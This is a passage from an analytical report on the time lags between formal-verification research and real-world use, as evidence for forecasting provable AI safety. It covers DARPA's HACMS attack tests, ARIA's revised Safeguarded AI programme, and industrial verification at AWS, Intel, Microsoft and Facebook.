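The main weakness of this reference class is that each lag combines the time it took to solve a problem with the time when nobody was asking for the solution. A 17-year lag might consist of 15 years of research and two of adoption, or the reverse. The difference is crucial for provable AI safety because a sudden rise in demand could shorten adoption but might do little to speed up the research.

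Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, shows how fast verification could go under regulatory pressure. The nuclear inspectorate set very demanding reliability requirements for the software that shuts the reactor down. Analysts compared the code with its specification procedure by procedure, and the team grew from 15 people at the start of 1992 to 95. The work took four and a half years and about 250 person-years of effort with the tools of the early 1990s. Pfleeger likewise lists the British defence ministry's use of formal methods as an example of accelerated adoption.

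Money and pressure aren't always enough, though. Everest had both, and a large team of experts, but did not finish the handshake proof. The academic record probably overstates the delay for a small component that an important customer urgently needs. It may understate the delay for a tool that still requires new theory, because Huang and colleagues chose only systems that had reached deployment.

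The table below separates the lags by payoff level. Where a case has two plausible starting dates, both appear.

| Payoff level | Case | Clock starts | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A flaw found | Issues in the TLS 1.3 draft | Everest funded, 2016 | about 2 at most |
| 2. A property proved | First HACL* algorithms | Everest funded, 2016 | about 1 |
| 2. A property proved | CompCert's back end | Project begins, about 2005 | about 4 |
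| 2. A property proved | Handshake code in the second miTLS | Everest funded, 2016 | never finished |
| 3. A real system demonstrated | Second miTLS in early Windows QUIC, with an unverified handshake | Everest funded, 2016 | 2 to 3 |
| 4. Routine use in one organisation | HACL* in Firefox | Everest funded, 2016 | 3 at most |
| 4. Routine use in one organisation | HACL* in Firefox | First version of F*, 2011 | 8 at most |
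| 4. Routine use in one organisation | EverParse in Azure | Everest funded, 2016 | 5 |
| 4. Routine use in one organisation | CompCert in safety-critical projects | Project begins, about 2005 | 13 at most |
| 5. Standard practice across an industry | Redwine and Riddle's average technology | Basic research | 17, or longer on Pfleeger's reading |
| 5. Standard practice across an industry | Formal verification of software | Early proofs, 1960s | more than 55 |

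## What deadline-driven government programmes achieved

Deadline-driven government programmes have a customer from the first day, whereas university groups often finished a proof when nobody was waiting to use it. This reference class contains two programmes. DARPA's HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) ran from 2012 to 2017 and put verified software on aircraft and ground vehicles. ARIA's Safeguarded AI started in 2024 and is due to end in 2027. Only Safeguarded AI set out to make AI itself safe. Two cases are too few to give a distribution of outcomes, so the reasons behind each result matter more than the average.

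### How DARPA organised HACMS

By 2012 it was clear that attackers could take over vehicles through their computers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes four ways researchers found to replace all the software in a car without touching it. One was a doctored song that played normally on a PC but took control of the car through its CD player.

Fisher, Launchbury and Richards managed HACMS, which had three phases of 18 months. At the end of each phase, the researchers had to hand over working vehicles for professional attackers to test. The air and ground teams each had an open vehicle that every researcher could study and a restricted one that only people connected with its owner could work on. The air team had a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. The ground team had a small army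 robot and a self-driving truck for moving heavy equipment. Researchers tried each technique on the open vehicle first, then engineers with access to the restricted one applied it there.

The air team's project was called SMACCM. Trustworthy Systems, which supplied its operating systems, gives the budget as US$18 million over four and a half years. The software company Galois worked on the flight-control code, Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota built tools for checking the design, and Boeing modified the helicopter. HACMS as a whole cost more because it also paid for the ground team and the attackers.

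The attackers, known as the Red Team, came from Draper Laboratory, the security firm Assured Information Security and Oxford University. They knew more about their target than most real attackers do. Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that they had the source code and all the documentation, and that they took part in design meetings.

### Rewriting some code and isolating the rest

DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study of the programme, reports that the researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. Most of the new code did not have a proof like seL4's, so although it was eight times the size of seL4, this does not show that verification took far less work than in 2009. The seL4 kernel has about 480,000 lines of proof for 10,000 lines of code, and at that ratio the rewritten code would have needed about 3.8 million lines of proof.

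The air team used a mixture of strong and weak guarantees. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (2018), describe four steps:

1. **Model the design.** The team wrote a formal description of the components and the connections between them. Each component had a contract, which promised certain outputs if the inputs met certain assumptions. A tool then tried to prove that the contracts of the parts implied the contract of the whole, and gave a counterexample if it failed. On the helicopter, the team used this tool to check that the aircraft ignores orders from ground stations without enough authority.
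2. **Write components in a safer language.** Galois developed a language called Ivory that rules out many common mistakes. Arrays have a fixed length, for instance, and a program cannot do arithmetic on memory addresses. Ivory code compiles to C code that is memory-safe, meaning that it cannot read or write where it shouldn't.
3. **Isolate the remaining code.** On the mission computer, which communicates with the ground, seL4 kept critical code and untrusted code in separate partitions.
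4. **Generate the final system from the model.** A tool called Trusted Build produced the code that joins the components, so that the running system would have the same connections as the design.

Ivory makes every program written in it memory-safe without a new proof each time. It does not guarantee that the program computes the right answer, so a flight controller written in Ivory could still steer the wrong way. Accepting this weaker guarantee was a large part of why the team could rebuild a whole vehicle in one phase.

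Isolation made the approach practical for old systems. The quadcopter's original software was a single block, so an attacker who broke into any part of it could reach everything. With partitions, engineers could leave some old code as it was and protect the rest from it. Fisher compares this to strengthening an existing building against earthquakes.

### The attack tests

The Red Team began with six weeks of access to the unmodified vehicles. By February 2013 it had taken control of every research vehicle in the programme. Fisher and colleagues describe how the team connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the quadcopter itself. The team broke into Boeing's helicopter within an hour, through flaws involving third-party components, and went on to take over the flight-control computer. Boeing's engineers had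 been confident that the helicopter was immune, according to DARPA.

The rebuilt quadcopter was ready after 16 months. It still lacked about a fifth of its original ability to navigate between GPS waypoints. But the air team had proved that its software was memory-safe, that it would discard any malformed or unauthenticated message, and that it would eventually act on every valid message. The Red Team tried for six weeks to disrupt it by radio and failed.

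The helicopter came next. Its mission computer now ran seL4, with the camera software in its own partition. The Red Team again had six weeks and again failed to break in remotely.

DARPA then gave the attackers full administrator rights inside the camera partition, so they could run any code there. They could wreck the camera software, but they could not get out of the partition or disrupt the rest of the aircraft. A proof about seL4 already implied this result. The test was still useful because it checked assumptions that the proof could not, such as whether the engineers had set up the partitions correctly and whether the hardware behaved as expected.

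The final test took place in flight. DARPA says the attackers tried to break out of the camera partition while two test pilots were flying the helicopter, but they failed, and the pilots noticed no difference in how the software performed. Fisher and colleagues instead describe an attack on the quadcopter in flight, which destroyed the camera software but left the flight controls unaffected. Both events probably happened, since Cofer and colleagues report cyberattacks during flights of both aircraft. The final version of the helicopter's software withstood one attack from an infected maintenance device in a USB socket and another from camera software that tried to change the route.

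The helicopter's flight tests with the new software also took place 18 months earlier than planned, a rare exception to the planning fallacy.

### What HACMS inherited

HACMS was quick partly because others had already done some of the hardest work. Fisher and colleagues write that two existing verified programs, seL4 and CompCert, were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund it. Both had taken years of research. A programme with the same budget in 2002 would have had neither, and its managers would have had much less reason to expect success.

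Automatic solvers had also improved. These programs search for values that make a long logical formula true, and verification tools rely on them for routine steps. Fisher and colleagues cite an experiment that ran old and new solvers on the same 2011 machine. The best solver from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems and the best from 2011 took 40 seconds, a 25-fold improvement from better algorithms alone.

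DARPA's researchers could also choose what to verify. They mostly wrote new code with verification in mind. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying everything, and against trying to verify existing code, because its programmers will have made choices that complicate the proof. A provable safety tool that has to work with somebody else's finished software may therefore take longer than HACMS did.

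### What HACMS left unproved

The guarantees had several gaps, most of which the researchers stated openly:

- They assumed that the hardware was correct, and most tests excluded attackers with physical access to the vehicle.
- The helicopter's flight-control computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a proof. The team accepted this because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world.
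- Most of the Trusted Build tool had no proof either, so an error in it could in principle have broken the match between design and running system.
- Anyone could still jam the radio link, and someone who stole an authorised operator's identity could give the aircraft any order.

The Red Team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), says the vehicles had "an unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack, but that vulnerabilities remained at the end, some of them in the specifications. In the last phase, the air team had added a geofence, a software boundary that an aircraft must not cross, and the Red Team found a way to make one of the air vehicles cross it. The Red Team also found a way to crash a ground vehicle into obstacles, because its software had a poor model of how quickly it could brake.

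These two failures are the most relevant part of HACMS for anyone trying to prove that an AI system is safe in the physical world. seL4's isolation depends on facts about a processor, which engineers can describe quite precisely, while a braking guarantee depends on a model of a heavy vehicle on real ground, which is harder to make precise.

DARPA's statement that nobody has yet hacked the system is therefore too strong if it covers every kind of failure. A narrower version is well supported. In a passage that Cofer and colleagues quote, the Red Team reported no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in any of the verified components it assessed in the final phase.

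### Slow spread after the demonstrations

During the last phase of HACMS, researchers studied how to use its methods on small ground robots, military trucks, ship control systems, networked weapons and satellites. Every study produced a report, but only some included a working proof of concept. DARPA says it has since successfully applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks.

The programme's managers hoped that military buyers would start to require proofs in their contracts. Suppliers would then have to learn how to produce them, and could use the same skills on civilian products such as insulin pumps. In the McCain defence act of 2018, Congress told the Department of Defense to study methods like those of HACMS, but did not require anyone to use them.

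The demonstrations have held up. On 6 August 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to the hacker conference DEF CON and invited participants to attack it. Gernot Heiser (2021) announced afterwards that they had failed. This is further evidence that the software was secure, but it is little evidence of adoption, because the target was still the old research vehicle. In 2023, DARPA chose HACMS as its most impactful programme from ten years earlier.

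Yet in April 2025 the agency was still trying to persuade the rest of the military to use the methods. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* says that, until recently, complexity had kept the defence industry from widely adopting verified software. The paper calls for rapid action and lists drawbacks that academic projects had also encountered, including the need for expertise, a steep learning curve and unpolished tools.

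A newer DARPA programme, PROVERS, is meant to reduce these obstacles by developing tools that guide ordinary engineers towards easily verified designs and reduce the work of repairing proofs when code changes. Its work on seL4 was still at an early stage in September 2025, when Cofer, first author of the 2018 helicopter paper, presented Collins's simulated drone mission. Collins left the autonomy software unmodified, which took less work than the rewriting in HACMS but left more of the system unverified. The team still had to move to newer flight hardware, and planned to add a firewall and a monitor for the software's behaviour.

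HACMS took about a year and a half to show that a quadcopter could withstand professional attackers, three years to fly seL4 on a helicopter, and four and a half to test that helicopter against attacks in flight. More than twelve years after the programme started, there was still no wide use across the defence industry. The lag to routine use in some part of the military is harder to state, because DARPA says that tools have moved to the armed services for further development and operational use but doesn't name a system with a date.

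One reason for the gap is that DARPA could pay Boeing to modify one helicopter but did not control the wider market. Other suppliers still faced the cost and delay of learning new methods, usually without a contract that rewarded them for it. Fisher and colleagues note that software makers have traditionally not had to pay for the damage their bugs cause, which weakens the case for spending more on proofs. They also cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods, so there would have been too few people to meet a sudden rise in demand.

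### ARIA's original plan

Safeguarded AI was organised like HACMS but started from much less mature technology. Dalrymple wanted to build a "gatekeeper", a workflow in which AI helps produce narrower AI systems with proved safety limits. The programme followed the guaranteed safe AI approach, which uses a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. AI would help experts write the model and the specification, then train a controller and search for the proof.

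Dalrymple divided the programme into three areas, each meant to answer one objection:

| Objection | Area | Planned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Scaffolding | Tools that let experts in fields such as power or epidemics write models and specifications |
| Training an AI to meet such a specification would not be economically competitive | Machine learning | A controller with proved limits that outperforms unproved ones in simulation |
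| Nobody would use the result | Applications | An organisation running such a system in production |

For the demonstrations, Dalrymple looked for problems where scientists already understood the subject and the difficulty came from the number of components. The problems also had to have existing methods in use, so that people could compare the new controller with them. Candidates included power grids, supply chains and mobile phone networks.

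The programme also had a diplomatic aim. Dalrymple used a simple game-theoretic model to argue that competing AI developers could agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. This would work if the route to safety took less than 15 years and the restricted systems delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. A successful demonstration was supposed to help persuade people that both conditions were realistic.

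ARIA released the money in stages. The first funding call opened in April 2024 and offered up to £3.5 million for a year of theoretical work. The first applications phase had £5.4 million, mainly for working out what users needed and collecting data. For machine learning, ARIA (2025) offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to write full proposals, with a single £18 million award to follow.

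### The cancelled machine-learning award

ARIA advertised that award, which made up nearly a third of the programme's £59 million budget, on 25 June 2025. The winner had to be a non-profit organisation based in Britain, with excellent computer security and at least £3.6 million from other funders. Companies and universities could not hold the grant directly, but they could set up a separate non-profit to hold it. ARIA was cautious because Dalrymple had warned in 2024 that success in this area would also make AI easier to misuse.

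Applications closed on 1 October, and the winner would start in early 2026 and finish by the end of 2027. A new organisation would have had only two years to recruit researchers and deliver the machine learning that the rest of the workflow depended on.

ARIA's call for proposals also set out dates for the other areas. By November 2025 ARIA had dropped the award, and in 2026 it changed the applications as well:

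| Planned date | Original milestone | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Choose two to four application areas for full products | ARIA cancelled this phase |
| September 2026 | Finish the specification of the modelling and proof language | ARIA kept and expanded the tooling work |
| August–September 2027 | Finish the software and hand its maintenance to the machine-learning organisation | The software work continues, but that organisation does not exist |
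| End of 2027 | Deliver deployable products or real pilots | Cybersecurity demonstrations took their place |

Dalrymple explained the decision in an interview with ARIA published on 28 November 2025. Over the previous year, every leading AI model had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, supported this impression. Many of the abilities ARIA had planned to fund now seemed likely to appear soon in ordinary commercial models. Dalrymple had come to think ARIA would probably reject all applicants. The agency's chief technology officer then asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" and the chief executive agreed.

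ARIA's decision to abandon a central part of its plan was reasonable, since there is little point in spending £18 million of public money on abilities that AI companies are about to supply anyway. It also shows how quickly a crash programme can change course. The decision came about five months after ARIA invited applications for that part of the plan, when applicants had already been preparing 50-page proposals.

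Before the change, the machine-learning organisation was supposed to maintain the programme's software after 2027. Ammann now lists maintenance of the open-source tools among the unsettled questions, so Safeguarded AI could have the same maintenance problem as many academic verification projects.

### The turn to cybersecurity

The tooling area received the £18 million, and ARIA widened its purpose. The tools had been meant mainly for AI that controls physical systems. ARIA now wants a general kit that large groups of AI agents can use to write and check proofs about software, hardware and scientific models. Dalrymple expects AI companies to use the kit for training too, because a proof checker gives a model feedback that is hard to cheat.

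ARIA then cancelled the planned second round on physical systems such as power grids and made cybersecurity the main focus, while letting existing projects finish. Its programme page also lists microelectronics as a likely early subject.

Shorter AI timelines and the faster feedback in information technology were only part of the explanation. ARIA also said that one of its original assumptions, that high-risk AI might not become openly available, had turned out to be false. If it had held, access through a gatekeeper could have been a much safer alternative to general-purpose chatbots. Now that powerful models were widely available, a safe route for some users would do less to protect everyone else.

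Another reason Ammann gives in the May 2026 thesis is that a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. The new aim is to make society more resilient, for example by securing critical software before AI-assisted attackers can exploit it. This substantially changes what the programme could deliver. Secure software limits the damage that AI systems or their users can cause through computers, whereas an agreement to put all powerful AI behind proved limits would have restricted what the systems do.

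The new plan is also much closer to HACMS. Ammann cites the helicopter as evidence that the approach can work in principle, and hopes AI can remove its main limitation, that proofs became very laborious for larger systems. A funding call open until July 2026 had one track for teams that build and verify security-critical components and another for teams that attack them, much like the two sides in HACMS. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

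Ammann still wants to move on to more ambitious targets, namely AI controllers, energy and medical devices, as the tools improve, and may open another funding call in 2027. But these targets no longer have the firm delivery date they had in the 2025 plan. ARIA's *Funded projects* page now lists Safeguarded AI under "Trust Everything, Everywhere" instead of "Mathematics for Safe AI".

ARIA's results so far are mostly preparatory. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test AI tools. In May 2026, about two years in, Ammann still described the programme's main demonstrations as goals for the end of 2027. In less than two years, HACMS had a rebuilt quadcopter that had survived six weeks of attacks, but HACMS had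 started with a finished kernel, while ARIA had to begin with the theory of its modelling language.

### Using the two programmes in a forecast

Each lag below runs from the start of the programme:

| Payoff level | Case | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2. A property proved | Memory safety and message handling on the quadcopter | 16 months at most |
| 3. A real system demonstrated | Quadcopter withstands six weeks of attacks | about 1.5 years |
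| 3. A real system demonstrated | Helicopter flies with seL4 | 3 years |
| 3. A real system demonstrated | Helicopter withstands attacks in flight | 4.5 years |
| 3. A real system demonstrated | ARIA's AI controllers for physical systems | second round cancelled |
| 3. A real system demonstrated | ARIA's verified security software | planned for 3.5 years at most |
| 4. Routine use in one organisation | HACMS tools in the American armed services | reported, but without a date |
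| 5. Standard practice across an industry | Verified software in the American defence industry | more than 12 years |

HACMS was probably more successful than the average programme. DARPA singled it out as the programme from its year with the greatest impact, and proponents of provable safety cite it because it went well. Treating it as typical would introduce survivorship bias.

The HACMS figures apply to projects that, like HACMS, start with a verified component, have a specific machine to protect and use a specification that is mostly about software. It is reasonable to expect such a project to produce a demonstration within one and a half to five years. A verified firewall or a secure system for containing AI agents could qualify, depending on how much of it already exists.

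The class offers much less support when the proof is about what an AI controller does in the physical world. The only programme to attempt such a proof on a fixed schedule cancelled the planned products before anyone could build them. ARIA gave strategic reasons for the change, so the cancellation does not show that the idea was technically impossible. But a forecaster has to allow for the chance that the funder will want something else by the time the original payoff is due. That risk is likely to be higher in AI than it was for helicopters, because Boeing's aircraft changed little between 2012 and 2017, whereas Dalrymple's assumptions about AI were out of date in under two years.

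## How fast in-house industrial teams got results

A company that verifies its own code has less persuading to do than DARPA had, because it employs the programmers, chooses the tools and bears the losses when something breaks. The best-known cases in this reference class are cloud services at Amazon, processors at Intel, device drivers and cryptography at Microsoft, and mobile apps at Facebook, now Meta. The efforts that reached routine use took between two and nine years to get there. They were quick largely because most of them proved much less than the seL4 team did.

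### Design checking at Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS) stores other companies' data on huge numbers of machines, any of which can fail at any moment. Around 2011, AWS engineer Chris Newcombe was unhappy about the bugs that persisted in such systems. He had ruled out formal methods because they had a reputation for working only on tiny problems, but he reconsidered after a researcher used one to find serious bugs in Chord, a respected distributed system from MIT.

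Newcombe settled on TLA+, a language the computer scientist Leslie Lamport created for describing designs. An engineer writes down the states a system can be in, the events that can change its state (including crashes and lost messages), and a property that must always hold, such as "no saved data is ever lost". A program called a model checker then explores every state the design can reach and reports any sequence of events that breaks the property.

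Few colleagues had time to learn it. Brooker (2022), one of the engineers involved, recalls that some people didn't believe anyone could achieve correct software, while others hadn't yet had enough trouble to think they needed help.

The first big success came with DynamoDB, a database that AWS launched in January 2012. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) reports that DynamoDB's designer, Tim Rath, had already tested the code extensively and written informal proofs, which found several bugs. Rath then learned TLA+ and described the design in a couple of weeks. The model checker, running on ten machines, found that the database could lose data after a particular series of failures and recoveries.

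The shortest example of the bug took 35 steps. If four things could happen at each step, there would be 4³⁵ possible sequences, or about 10²¹, so random tests would have almost no chance of hitting the right one. A model checker has less to search because many sequences lead to the same state, which it needs to examine only once.

Other teams soon had similar experiences. Bogdan Munteanu spent two weeks learning TLA+ and using it to describe an algorithm with a bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. The model checker found the bug in seconds, then showed that the fix the team had already designed and reviewed didn't work. By 2015, seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and managers were setting aside engineering time for it. AWS had therefore reached routine use in four years at most.

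These engineers checked designs rather than code, and when colleagues asked how they knew that the finished program matched the verified design, they answered, "we do not know". The model checker also examined only limited-size versions of the system, which gave Rath high confidence but not a proof for every size.

Newcombe and colleagues reported that engineers at all levels got useful results within two to three weeks, some by studying in the evenings and at weekends. But ten years later, *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, by Brooker and Desai, reported that many engineers struggled to become productive with TLA+ as AWS spread formal methods beyond the first teams. The early users were probably not typical, since several had taken up TLA+ on their own initiative.

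AWS responded by changing the tool. Since 2019 it has developed P, a language that represents a design as a set of programs sending each other messages, which is closer to how Amazon's developers already think. In 2023 it added PObserve, which compares the logs of a running system with the P description. This partly closes the gap between design and code, but it covers only what the system has done.

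### Access policies at AWS

AWS customers write policies that state who may read or change their files, and a mistake can make private files public. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes Zelkova, a tool that looks for such mistakes. In one example, a policy for a university course lets everybody read everything in the course folder but denies students access to the exam answers. People who aren't students can still read the answers, which is easy to overlook.

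Zelkova translates policies into logical formulas and compares them:

for every request r, if policy X allows r, then policy Y allows r

Here X is the customer's policy and Y is the limit it should stay within. An automatic solver either proves the statement or finds a request that X allows and Y forbids, such as the stranger opening the answers. Policies contain no loops, which makes them much easier to analyse than ordinary programs. Zelkova answered 99% of questions about real policies in under 160 milliseconds, and by 2018 AWS was running it many millions of times a day. The project's starting date is less clear, so it is better evidence of how heavily such a tool can be used than of how quickly a team can get results.

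AWS designed Cedar, a policy language introduced in 2023, to make proofs easier. The team wrote one version in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for verification, and proved several security properties of it. Customers run a separate version written in Rust, which the proofs don't directly cover. The team tests the Rust version by comparing its answers with those of the Dafny version. Brooker and Desai say that AWS finds proofs worth the considerable investment for critical security boundaries, and they describe a range of methods that need less investment for everything else.

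### Intel after the Pentium division bug

In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes got divisions wrong. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, for example, gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382, because a lookup table on the chip had missing entries. Intel eventually offered to replace the processors and took a charge of $475 million. It had a clear financial reason to verify its chips, since a manufacturer can't easily repair a chip after selling it.

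Intel's engineers had verified the Pentium Pro's floating-point arithmetic by 1999. They then used formal verification on a large scale for the Pentium 4, released in November 2000, and found more than 100 bugs before manufacture. They thought that about 20 of these would have escaped every other check. For the Core i7, released in 2008, they formally verified the part of the processor that executes instructions and dropped conventional coverage-driven testing of it. The verification took about 20 person-years.

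Routine use began roughly six years after the division bug, and proofs replaced much of the testing of one major component 14 years after it. The starting date is approximate because the bug gave Intel a reason to act but doesn't show when Intel committed people and money.

Intel also used TLA+ to check designs before engineers wrote the detailed hardware description. Lamport's *Industrial Use of TLA+* reports that, in the areas this checking covered, only one bug in the processor's internal organisation reached finished chips. As with the poor braking model in HACMS, the mistake was in an assumption. The engineers had accepted an unfounded claim that some of the logic would never interact with certain protocols.

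### Static Driver Verifier at Microsoft

A device driver is the software that connects Windows to a printer, disk or other device. Most drivers run inside the Windows kernel, so a faulty one can crash the whole computer, and users blame Microsoft even if another company wrote it. In early 2000, two Microsoft researchers, Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani, started building SLAM, a program that checks whether drivers follow the rules for interacting with Windows.

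One rule is that a driver must acquire and release a lock in strict alternation. This fragment obeys it:

```
if x > 0: acquire(lock)
copy_data()
if x > 0: release(lock)
```

SLAM checks the fragment as follows, assuming that copying the data leaves x unchanged:

1. It makes a simplified version of the program that ignores x, so each "if" can go either way.
2. It searches this version for a violation and finds a path that skips "acquire" but performs "release".
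3. It tests that path against the original program. The path needs x to be both positive and not positive, so it can't happen.
4. It adds the fact "x > 0" to the simplified version and searches again. No violation remains, so the fragment obeys the rule for every x.

This keeps the problem small, because SLAM adds only the facts it needs for one rule. *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* (Ball, Cook and colleagues, 2004) reports that on 9 March 2001, SLAM found a bug in a floppy-disk driver that a Windows manager had supplied as a test. By the end of that summer, it had found two bugs that nobody knew about. The team released a more convenient version, Static Driver Verifier (SDV), inside Microsoft on 3 September 2002.

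The project then nearly failed. SDV had run on only about twenty drivers, it handled certain kinds of rule badly, and a new programme manager from Windows expected the research to be finished. Nobody had agreed on what would count as success. A Windows manager helped the team write down targets for speed, memory and accuracy, including no more than one false alarm in every four reports. Opinion in the Windows division was still divided in April 2003, when a vice-president approved the team's request to turn SDV into a product.

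For Windows 7, released in 2009, Microsoft used SDV as a quality gate for its own drivers and the samples it gave to other companies. According to *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, SDV ran after all the other tools and still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. That was nine years after the project began, although Microsoft had already tried SDV on Windows Vista drivers.

SDV could prove that a driver followed a particular rule, but not that a printer driver printed the right page. It also could not handle very large programs or prove properties that depend on complicated data structures in memory. The team spent some of the time making the method usable by non-specialists. A senior manager had complained, "It takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules." By 2009, engineers and interns without a background in verification had written or revised 150 of the more than 210 rules.

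### Infer at Facebook

Facebook saved time by buying a team that already had a tool. In July 2013 it acquired Monoidics, a London company whose product, Infer, checks code for bugs such as memory leaks and attempts to use data that doesn't exist.

Infer is based on separation logic, which Peter O'Hearn, John Reynolds and others developed around 2000 for reasoning about computer memory. In this logic, P ∗ R means that P and R are true of separate parts of memory. The notation {P} C {Q} means that if P holds before the code C runs, then Q holds afterwards. The central rule is:

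if {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

In other words, running C doesn't affect facts about memory that C doesn't touch. (The rule also requires that C doesn't change any variable mentioned in R.) Infer can therefore analyse one function separately from the rest of the app, and save a summary for use elsewhere. When a programmer edits a few functions in an app with millions of lines of code, Infer doesn't need to reanalyse the whole app.

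At first, Facebook ran Infer on the apps overnight and gave programmers a list of problems, almost none of which they fixed. Facebook then showed programmers the warnings while colleagues were reviewing their changes, and they fixed more than 70%. The analysis was the same, but this time the programmers had the code fresh in their minds.

Infer was part of normal development for Facebook's main Android and iPhone apps within two years of the purchase, by the time Facebook made it open source in June 2015. But Infer is a bug-finder that can raise false alarms and miss bugs, so a clean report doesn't guarantee that an app is free of the problems Infer looks for.

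### Verified cryptography in SymCrypt

Microsoft's most recent project is much closer to full verification. On 10 June 2025, it announced that it was rewriting SymCrypt, the cryptographic library used in Windows and Xbox, in the programming language Rust and would verify the new code. The project began with ML-KEM, a method for exchanging encryption keys that should resist attacks by quantum computers.

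Thirteen months later, in *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* (2026), the team reported complete proofs for ML-KEM and for SHA-3, which computes short fingerprints of data. The verified code was already running in Windows Insider builds, the preview versions that Microsoft gives to volunteers, which makes this a demonstration in a real system but not yet routine use in the ordinary version of Windows.

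The thirteen months understate the lag because a preliminary Rust version of ML-KEM already existed on the day of the announcement, and researchers had published the main tool, Aeneas, in 2022. Aeneas translates Rust code into Lean, where the team proves that the code meets the official standard. Engineers can write the Rust code in their usual way, which avoids the objections to generated code that HACL* and similar tools faced.

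*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) reports 16,680 lines of verified Rust and about 237,000 lines of Lean so far. Almost half of the Rust is experimental code that Microsoft doesn't distribute with SymCrypt, and ML-KEM and SHA-3 together account for about 4,100 lines. The proofs show that the code gives the correct result for every valid input and never crashes. They assume that the Rust compiler and the translation into Lean are correct, and they don't rule out secrets leaking through timing differences.

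The work also exposed several bugs. One was in a function for FrodoKEM, an alternative to ML-KEM. The function should return 255 if two lists of numbers are equal and 0 if they differ. It combines the differences into one number d, subtracts 1, divides by 256 and rounds down. If d is 512, the result is 1 instead of 0. Dividing by 65,536 fixes this, because d is always smaller than that.

SymCrypt's verification speed isn't directly comparable with that of the older cases, because AI wrote most of the proofs. One part of ML-KEM initially took about six months to verify. Ho and colleagues now need about a week of an AI agent's time and a few days of human review to specify, write and verify an additional algorithm.

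### Why these teams were quick

The SDV project itself provides the strongest evidence that ownership matters. Microsoft fixed every bug that SDV found in its own drivers, but has no reliable figures for drivers written by other companies. It could influence those companies by making code analysis a condition of certifying drivers for Windows servers, but it couldn't assign an employee to make the repairs. Microsoft also controlled the rules that drivers had to follow. When its engineers designed a new driver interface, they tried to rework any part whose rules they could not express naturally for SDV.

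A company that verifies its own software also gets the benefit of the work it pays for. AWS pays for the two weeks an engineer spends on TLA+, and it would have to answer to customers if their data disappeared. An AI company verifying the software used to contain its own agents would have some of the same incentives.

In-house teams could also stop once they had enough assurance. Facebook wanted fewer crashes, so it accepted a tool that missed some bugs. AWS needed sound designs for its storage systems and relied on ordinary testing for the code. Academic researchers often need a new or complete result to publish, but a company can benefit from a partial check even if it isn't new.

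Large organisations can also spread the work of writing a specification over many uses. In one run, Microsoft checked 100 drivers against 80 rules in about 30 hours on a single machine. Writing the rules was slow, but each one applied to thousands of drivers. AWS reuses its formal descriptions to check designs, test finished code and monitor running systems. A team with only one program would have to justify all that work by its benefit to that program.

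### Problems with the evidence

Most of what is known about these projects comes from the companies that ran them, often from the people whose work was being evaluated. Newcombe and colleagues are sure that AWS would not have found certain bugs by other means, but this is a judgement, since no second team looked for the same bugs with conventional methods. SymCrypt comes closer to such a comparison. Microsoft's engineers independently found the SHA-3 bug by comparing the outputs of different programs, and outside auditors found an error in ML-KEM that the proofs had also exposed. Verification may often find bugs that other methods would also find, but sooner.

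Companies seldom publish histories of tools they abandoned, so survivorship bias is particularly bad in this class. SDV is a partial exception because Microsoft eventually cut it, and the 2024 version of the Windows driver kit no longer includes it. In the *SDV Deprecation Announcement*, a member of the driver-kit team explained that Microsoft would concentrate on CodeQL, a tool that lets programmers search code as if it were a database. CodeQL works on more kinds of driver and is easier to extend, and a separate team at GitHub, which Microsoft owns, maintains its core.

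CodeQL can't run SDV's rules directly, and the team admitted that it couldn't yet offer the same checks. Nothing in the announcement suggests that SDV had stopped working. Microsoft decided that its staff would be more useful elsewhere, about 15 years after SDV became a quality gate for Windows 7. A proof tool in routine use can therefore disappear for ordinary budget reasons, and a forecast of when a payoff will arrive doesn't establish how long it will last.

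The short lags also leave out decades of earlier research. Ball and colleagues list "standing on shoulders" among the reasons for SLAM's success. SLAM relies on model checking, which dates from 1981, 28 years before the Windows 7 release. Infer became routine about 15 years after the first work on separation logic. Work on Lean began in 2013, 13 years before SymCrypt's proofs. These lags are much like the academic ones when counted from the underlying theory.

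Experienced people also moved between the three reference classes. Byron Cook, whom Microsoft hired in 2002 to help turn SLAM into a product, later worked on Zelkova at AWS. Andrew Gacek, who had co-written the 2018 account of the HACMS helicopter, also worked on Zelkova. Several members of the SymCrypt team had worked on Project Everest. *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026) introduces Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, as a vice-president at AWS. A company without access to such people would probably need longer.

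### Lags in the in-house cases

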